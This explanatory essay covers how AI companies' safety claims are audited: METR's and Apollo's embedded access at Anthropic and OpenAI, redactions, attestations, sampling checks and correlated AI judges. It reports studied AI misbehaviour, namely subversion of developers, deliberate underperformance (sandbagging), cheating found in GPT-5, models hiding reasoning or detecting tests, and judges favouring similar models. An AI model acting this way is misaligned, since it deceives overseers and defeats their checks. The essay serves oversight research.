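At the hospital, an AAL-1 auditor might run the alert on records that the analyst selected. An AAL-2 auditor would choose the patient files herself, interview the night staff and read the minutes of the committee that set the threshold. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be sure that nobody had kept a batch of missed cases out of the files. This top level is out of reach because, to confirm that no other records exist, an auditor has to know everywhere they could be.

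The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, so auditors could conclude in an AAL-2 audit that a company's models are dangerous. Press releases may well obscure this, because a higher number sounds like a better grade. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They therefore want auditors to state their assumptions, and a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails.

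Companies have legitimate secrets, and the paper suggests ways to protect them without refusing auditors access. For instance, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or the auditors could use AI to summarise information that the company can't share directly.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders examine the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

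CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the scheme.

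Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

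The two news reports both name customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but CNA lists them as things METR may not see, whereas UA.News lists them as things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because a reviewer who has read confidential material can use it to reach her conclusion even if she can't publish it. If METR can't see a model's architecture, it has to take Anthropic's word on any question that depends on it.

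Anthropic originally wanted different terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access.

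### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are based on specific tasks. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions), that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. For this work, OpenAI will share relevant code, training data and results, and let Apollo query versions of models saved during training.

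Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone outside the approved group contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter employees with bad news, the people a reviewer most needs to hear from, because OpenAI would learn that they had approached Apollo.

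Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. This rule can prevent an engineer's loose remark from misleading readers or getting the engineer into trouble, but it also lets a company keep an awkward fact out of a report by declining to confirm it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can do the same for redactions, and will list questions it couldn't assess.

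The other assessors have different terms. For the training run it will assess, METR can study saved versions of the model, its outputs in training and tests, and OpenAI's monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had asked for in its proposal for such an assessment. The scope of a second METR assessment, on whether OpenAI's monitoring would recognise bad behaviour, was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests are sufficient, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. That later study may be the most revealing, because even excellent tests don't help if the company ignores the results.

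OpenAI had already tried a tighter arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and that the researchers worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

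| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Six | Six | Two |
| Internal access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims | Internal code and documentation |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees selected by OpenAI | Some technical staff |
| Company's power over the public report | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; attestation of what staff say | Redactions of sensitive information in a summary |
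| Can reviewers disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain their effect | No |

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. In November many safety researchers concluded that he had not kept his promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

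OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

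The reply shows that OpenAI is giving away something of value, but not that it has kept the promise. Employees can question a colleague without asking the company's permission each time, and they can follow something odd from one team's records into another's. A reviewer with a fixed list of claims can't go beyond the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which he says nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but finds that they fall short of the commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed on September 29, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

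A narrower arrangement has one practical advantage, which is that readers can check afterwards whether the evaluators did what they set out to do. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for this, while a team with unrestricted access might spend months on whatever caught its attention. An AI company could combine the two by agreeing on a few questions that the evaluators must answer and letting them choose how to spend the rest of their time.

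### What readers get to see

Even a reviewer who sees everything may be able to publish little of it. On November 5, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

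Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said Anthropic made them because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the speedup might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. The second reason is serious, but the same redactions served both purposes, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic hid for the public's safety and how much for its own advantage.

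McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic seems to have less room to redact under the October terms. The categories reported in the press don't obviously cover, for example, how quickly the test scores of unreleased models are rising. But the press reports may not list every category, so METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better guide than the announcement.

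In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is so young that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can reasonably keep a client's books private because other accountants know what a proper audit involves. If evaluators are still working out what counts as good evidence, other researchers need to see that evidence to correct them, and the field can't develop standards from verdicts alone.

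Her argument is strongest for methods and weakest for real secrets, such as a training technique that a rival could copy. A hospital can remove names from patient files without changing the number of missed cases, but at an AI company the number itself may be the secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the public reads a redacted report while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators read the full one. A regulator who has read both could at least check that the public version isn't misleading.

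An evaluator's right to disclose that something was redacted may matter more than how much was redacted. Someone who reads METR's November report knows that evidence is missing and can trust the conclusions a little less. Readers of the summary from the July pilot weren't told about particular gaps, so they might take silence on a subject for good news. Terms seem to have improved during 2026. Early in the year, the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report approved what non-public information METR could disclose. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators at least disclose that something was missing.

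### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Both see confidential records and can watch how an organisation behaves between formal reports. But examiners work for a public supervisor that can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices, while METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. METR can publish its findings, whereas supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank secret.

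Bank supervision also suggests that reviewers who work closely with an institution can come under its influence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His 2009 report described staff as too deferential to banks and afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed reported seeing colleagues come under a bank's influence within three weeks. In 2014, the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made while assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

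This evidence consists of interviews and one disputed case, so it can't show how often examiners grow too close to banks. But the examiners were public employees with legal powers, and they didn't need the banks to invite them back. METR's staff have less protection from the same pressures, and they work on laptops supplied by Anthropic, the company they are assessing. A company can often see what people open on its own equipment, so Anthropic might learn which records interest METR before METR writes anything.

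An evaluator could reduce the danger by rotating its staff and by giving each draft to a colleague who has never worked in the company's offices. But when someone rotates out after six months, her successor will need weeks to rebuild her understanding of the company's systems. Review by the outside colleague seems less disruptive, provided that the confidentiality terms let her read enough to challenge the draft.

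Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison for a different reason. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and procedures built up over decades. He expects six evaluators with an employee's access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the volume of documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

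Earlier assessments indicate how much work a review can take. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, six people working without holidays could complete about eleven such studies a year. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

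Six people don't have to read everything if they can choose what to read. If one monitoring record in a hundred contained a sign of misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 records would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such record. A company that couldn't predict the sample would also have a reason to keep all its records in order. If only one record in 100,000 contained such a sign, the chance would fall to 0.3 per cent. Evaluators usually need an employee to tell them where to look for something that rare. At Anthropic that employee can walk over to METR's desks, but at OpenAI, Apollo's team would have to inform the company before discussing anything of substance with an employee outside the approved group.

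## How an answer is checked

A reviewer who has access still has to decide how thoroughly to check an answer. Suppose the new head of clinical informatics tells the hospital's board that the sepsis alert missed 9 of the 40 patients who developed sepsis last month, or 22.5 per cent. The risk manager could check this figure in at least five ways. The later ones generally take more work and catch mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

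### Five ways to check one number

The risk manager could accept an attestation, in which the head signs a statement that the figure is correct. Having to sign may make him look at the figure again, and it gives the board someone to question later. But signing won't reveal errors he hasn't noticed. His predecessor would probably have signed her March figure, which left out the weekends.

She could read the documents behind the answer, starting with the analyst's spreadsheet and his definition of a miss. If the date column contained no Saturdays, she would notice within minutes. She would also see that he had not counted the six late flags as misses, and that including them would bring the total to 15.

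To repeat the analysis, she would give the same records to a second analyst and have him count from scratch. Suppose the first analyst matched alerts to patients by bed number. When one patient left and another took the same bed, an alert about the earlier patient could be counted as an alert about the new one. Nothing in the spreadsheet looks wrong, but the second analyst matches by patient number and finds 17 misses.

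Both analysts started from the same 40 patients, whom the hospital identified from the diagnosis codes that doctors enter at discharge. In a separate test, the risk manager would ignore that list and ask two doctors who haven't seen the alert's scores to read patient files and decide who had sepsis. If they find four more cases, three of which the alert missed, the count becomes 20 out of 44, or 45 per cent, which is twice the rate the head reported.

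When a reviewer's separate test gives a different result, the reviewer may be wrong. For example, OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.5 model did better on long hacking exercises when its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, condensed earlier steps so that the relevant ones stayed available. An outside tester whose harness lacked this feature would have underrated the model's hacking ability and made the model look safer than it was.

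Finally, she could check without warning. If everyone knows that she will examine October, the analyst may chase up missing records that month and the ward managers may remind the nurses about the alert. To avoid this, she could pick a month at random after it has ended. The surprise readings in Gujarat showed how much difference this can make. A reviewer can add surprise to any of the other methods.

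Unannounced checks are especially useful for safeguards that should always be working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Someone who sent harmless test requests at random times might have found the gap much sooner. The hospital could test a promise the same way, by ringing the on-call IT manager at three in the morning and asking him to switch the alert off.

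The order is only a rough guide, because the best check depends on what might be wrong. If the dispute is over what counts as a miss, reading the documents will settle more than recounting, and in less time.

### How many files to re-read

A reviewer seldom has time to repeat all the work. Suppose the analyst sorted 200 patient stays last quarter into sepsis caught, sepsis missed and no sepsis, and got 10 of them wrong. At twenty minutes per file, the risk manager would need nearly 67 hours to re-read them all. She instead re-reads 30 chosen at random, which takes ten hours.

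She finds no error only if all ten wrong files are among the 170 she didn't open. For the first wrong file, the chance is 170/200. If she missed that one, the chance for the second is 169/199, and so on down to 161/191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.19, so her chance of finding at least one wrong file is about 0.81.

Checking 60 files would raise the probability to 97 per cent. But if only two of the 200 were wrong, checking 30 would expose an error just 28 per cent of the time.

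The calculation assumes that she draws the files herself and recognises every error she reads. If she overlooks one error in five, her chance of finding any falls from 81 to about 73 per cent. If the analyst chooses the files, it could fall to zero.

If she corrects only the errors she finds in 30 files and approves the rest, most of the ten errors will stay in the figures, because 30 files contain one or two of them on average. One error in 30 files suggests about seven in 200, so finding one is a reason to read more files or send the whole count back.

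### Effective challenge in banks

A reviewer can find an error and still fail to get anyone to correct it. US bank regulators addressed this problem in their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). Banks use statistical models to approve loans, price securities and detect fraud, and they can lose a lot of money if a model is faulty. The regulators wanted every model to undergo "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify the model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes.

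The regulators named three conditions for challenging a model effectively. Challengers need incentives to criticise, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. They need the competence to analyse the model. They also need influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers. The regulators let developers do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviewed it critically.

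The third condition is easy to neglect. The hospital's risk manager may understand the alert and have no stake in it, yet the chief executive may thank her for every report and change nothing. The board could check what happened to each of her last ten objections. If the owner overrode all ten, he may have been right every time, but the board should want to see his reasons.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance with a new version, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as risk-based. They also rescinded older documents on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) reports that the threshold for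 applying the guidance rose from $1 billion to $30 billion in assets, that the definition of a model narrowed, and that banks must rewrite their policies around principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. American Banker quotes them as calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. So the guidance applies to a large bank's fraud score but not to a chatbot that advises customers. RiskTemplate tells banks to prepare for separate guidance on AI. Until it appears, banks have no specific instructions for the systems that are hardest to check, although they can still apply the three conditions to a chatbot.

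### OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist

AI evaluators still rely partly on attestation, the weakest of the five checks. In the summer of 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release to judge whether it or similar models in the near future could cause a catastrophic loss of control. METR worried that its measurements might be misleading, for example because a model might deliberately do badly on a test or its written reasoning might not reflect how it reached its answers.

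METR could investigate some of this itself. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many instances of the model cheating. For other facts, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", which in effect asked whether the company knew anything that would make the measured capabilities or the monitoring results misleading. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither was misleading.

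METR attributed the answers to OpenAI as a company, so a reader of the progress report can't tell whether they came from an engineer who had run the training or from a manager who had collected other people's replies. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it had trained the model, because METR could not confirm this from the finished model. If a company had trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, that reasoning would look as innocent as a well-behaved model's.

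The public had even less information, because METR removed details of the checklist and its specific language from the published report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. He thought a review by the company was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact". But exact wording matters more in an attestation than in most documents. A company commits itself to much more by writing "We did not train the model on its reasoning" than by writing "we are not aware of having done so".

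Such a checklist can still be useful because it makes the company look into questions it might otherwise ignore, and because a false answer to a specific question is hard to explain away if evidence emerges later. METR has continued to use the method. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it received updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire, along with access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published result.

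### Weak evidence for a correct conclusion

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 went further. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR worries most about AI research, because models that greatly sped up their own development could suddenly acquire dangerous abilities.

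METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, which relied heavily on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. It also noted from its own earlier research that people rarely give well-calibrated replies to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no", an error that someone can catch only by comparing the summary with the individual replies. Anthropic had also argued mainly about full automation, overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

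METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. METR's own tests supported the conclusion better than Anthropic's documents did. Since the model's release, those tests had indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields.

A company would be wrong to treat such a review as a success just because the reviewer confirmed the rating, since the same survey might give an equally reassuring result for a later model that was dangerous. METR recommended a larger survey with more precise answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. So METR had some of the influence that bank regulators wanted challengers to have, but only over the text of the report, not the release of the model,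 which was already in use.

METR was more satisfied with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though it wanted more analysis in places. PulseAugur, an automated news digest, reports that METR agreed the risk was low but had reservations about misbehaviour that tests might miss and about models that can detect when they are being tested. METR's agreement carries more weight because METR had also criticised Anthropic in public.

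Another review was a light check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would never hear of one that a company had vetoed.

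### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, the question had shifted from whether Anthropic's models could do research alone to how much they were speeding it up. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is saw less confidence in that rating because the models had become too capable for the company's best tests. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

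Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR had read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

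Both phrases are true of 1.97, but the choice between them mattered because Anthropic's policy contains a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research caused the change, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

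In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15, the date the August report applied to, was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high, but they make "not yet" less reassuring.

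According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share sale that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This doesn't contradict the August report, because more than three months had passed since July 15. But investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document, so a company has good reason to mention a threshold it is close to crossing.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

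METR published a second study on the same day, assessing how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff examined internal benchmark scores, training records, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, and interviewed employees. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score.

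METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had given an estimate of about 1.7, and adding newer, unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who tracked only public releases could have argued that the pace had hardly changed.

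A higher rate of progress could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next twelve months and found no convincing evidence of any. But its view on this changed several times as more data arrived, so it did not consider the question settled.

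Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They might have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow. For example, if a normal earlier rate would have been a fifth higher, an estimated speedup of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6. They might also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently risen further.

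The estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the interval includes values above and below two. METR also compared recent progress with the average over its earlier period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had progressed faster than that average for a sustained period before AI contributed much, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, still thinks the company has crossed the threshold.

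Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls and interviews. Those who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Cotra shows how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these two matter equally, researchers would have to do nine times as much work to triple the pace with the same computing power.

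Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she raises her guess to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. That is close to 12 but only weakly confirms it, because the result depends on assumed weights. Self-reports also have the same problems as the survey METR criticised in February, and METR called these self-reports hard to interpret.

METR mostly repeated the analysis and did not run a separate test. Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. If Anthropic had scored them too generously, METR would probably have made the same error. The range of records gave some protection against deliberate deception, because it would be difficult to make false test scores agree with the spending data, surveys and interviews.

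The public could not repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which is about 100 pages long. The missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, according to Cotra, and its analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for those conclusions. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

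### McCandlish's reply

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responded on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had formed them with complete independence. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions as the right decision but said Anthropic was still weighing their pros and cons.

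He had reason to play down the acceleration, so his agreement that it is happening is significant. But whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the exact amount of acceleration, and he did not commit to a figure. He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress and on where the company stood against its policy. That report would be another self-assessment, but readers could compare it with METR's figures.

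Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and obtain the full version of METR's report. Congress could then question both Anthropic and METR about evidence that neither can discuss in public. It would also need people who can interpret the data, since METR's staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks more than once.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

McCandlish and METR reached similar conclusions, but they had looked at much of the same data. Agreement between two reviewers is better evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

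Suppose each of two reviewers misses an error with probability q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability q². To allow for related misses, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus q². Their correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the variance of each score, which is q(1 − q). Rearranging gives the probability that both miss the error:

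q² + r·q(1 − q)

With q = 0.2, the first reviewer misses 20 of every 100 errors. The table shows how many of those 20 the second reviewer also misses.

| Correlation r | Errors both miss, per 100 | Errors the second reviewer rescues, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only half as many extra errors as an equally skilled one whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. The hospital might do better with someone less skilled who thinks differently. A reviewer who misses 40 per cent of errors, but independently of the first reviewer, would leave 8 errors in 100 undetected, compared with 12 for the more skilled but similar one.

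Reviewers are more likely to miss the same problems when they share training, data or assumptions, or when one reads the other's notes first. Two doctors who learned to look for fever may both miss sepsis in an elderly patient who is confused but has no fever. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may likewise share errors. A hospital can easily reduce the risk of shared misses by having the second doctor decide before she sees the first doctor's verdict. It could also pair a doctor with a nurse.

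The hospital can measure the correlation too. It could plant 100 known errors in old files and give them to both reviewers separately. If each misses 20 errors, and 12 of those are the same, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, since two reviewers who catch every misplaced decimal point may still overlook the same late diagnosis.

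## When an AI system writes or checks the answer

Organisations can now give part of the answering and part of the checking to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Two doctors might miss the same patient because they had the same training, and language models may have far more training in common than doctors do. One of the models may also be the system under review.

### Drafting an answer and rating behaviour

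When a model drafts an answer, the person who sends it is the respondent, because a board can't call in the model and hold it to what it wrote. In roughly the same way, AI agents did much of the analysis in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the three outside researchers had to defend the result.

A model can also review, either checking somebody's answer or rating how a system behaved. Anthropic used models as raters for its R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. Anthropic published the first figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

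The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

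Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged that Claude models rated how much of the work Claude had done. If the models overstated Claude's role equally in both months, that bias alone can't explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. The level is less certain than the rise, because a Slack message may not show whether a human directed a task closely or only supervised it. At least 64 per cent of the work was rated AL3, and if a tenth of that belonged at AL4, the headline figure would be over 32 per cent. If a quarter of the work rated AL4 belonged at AL3, it would be under 20 per cent.

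Anthropic could find out how far to trust the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's verdicts. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. Anthropic also plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

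Other measures don't need a model's opinion. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several, including the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the part spent on computers rather than people. An accountant could check that from the books, but it would be a cruder measure, since a company may also buy more chips because it has more money.

### What independence means between models

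A reader should first ask about the interests of the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and decide which results to publish, because the model itself has no salary or career at stake. Models can also fail to be independent of one another by making the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by humans and other models. They used "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text, and did not claim that a model has any notion of itself. An obvious remedy is to have a different model grade the text, and the organisers of several public rankings of AI models assume that this is enough.

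Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested that assumption. They first needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't be high for two accurate models merely because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They would choose the same wrong option on about a third of those 4, so they would agree on about 65.3 questions by chance alone.

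Now suppose that both are in fact right on 70 and wrong on 10, and that they choose the same wrong option all ten times. They agree on 80 questions. The measure, called CAPA, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. If the two models had chosen different wrong options on all ten questions, the score would fall to about 0.13. An older measure would give the same score in both cases, because it counts any question that both models get wrong as agreement. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability a model assigns to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as opposites.

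Goel and colleagues then put 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once as free text. Nine models judged the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Meta's large Llama model, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

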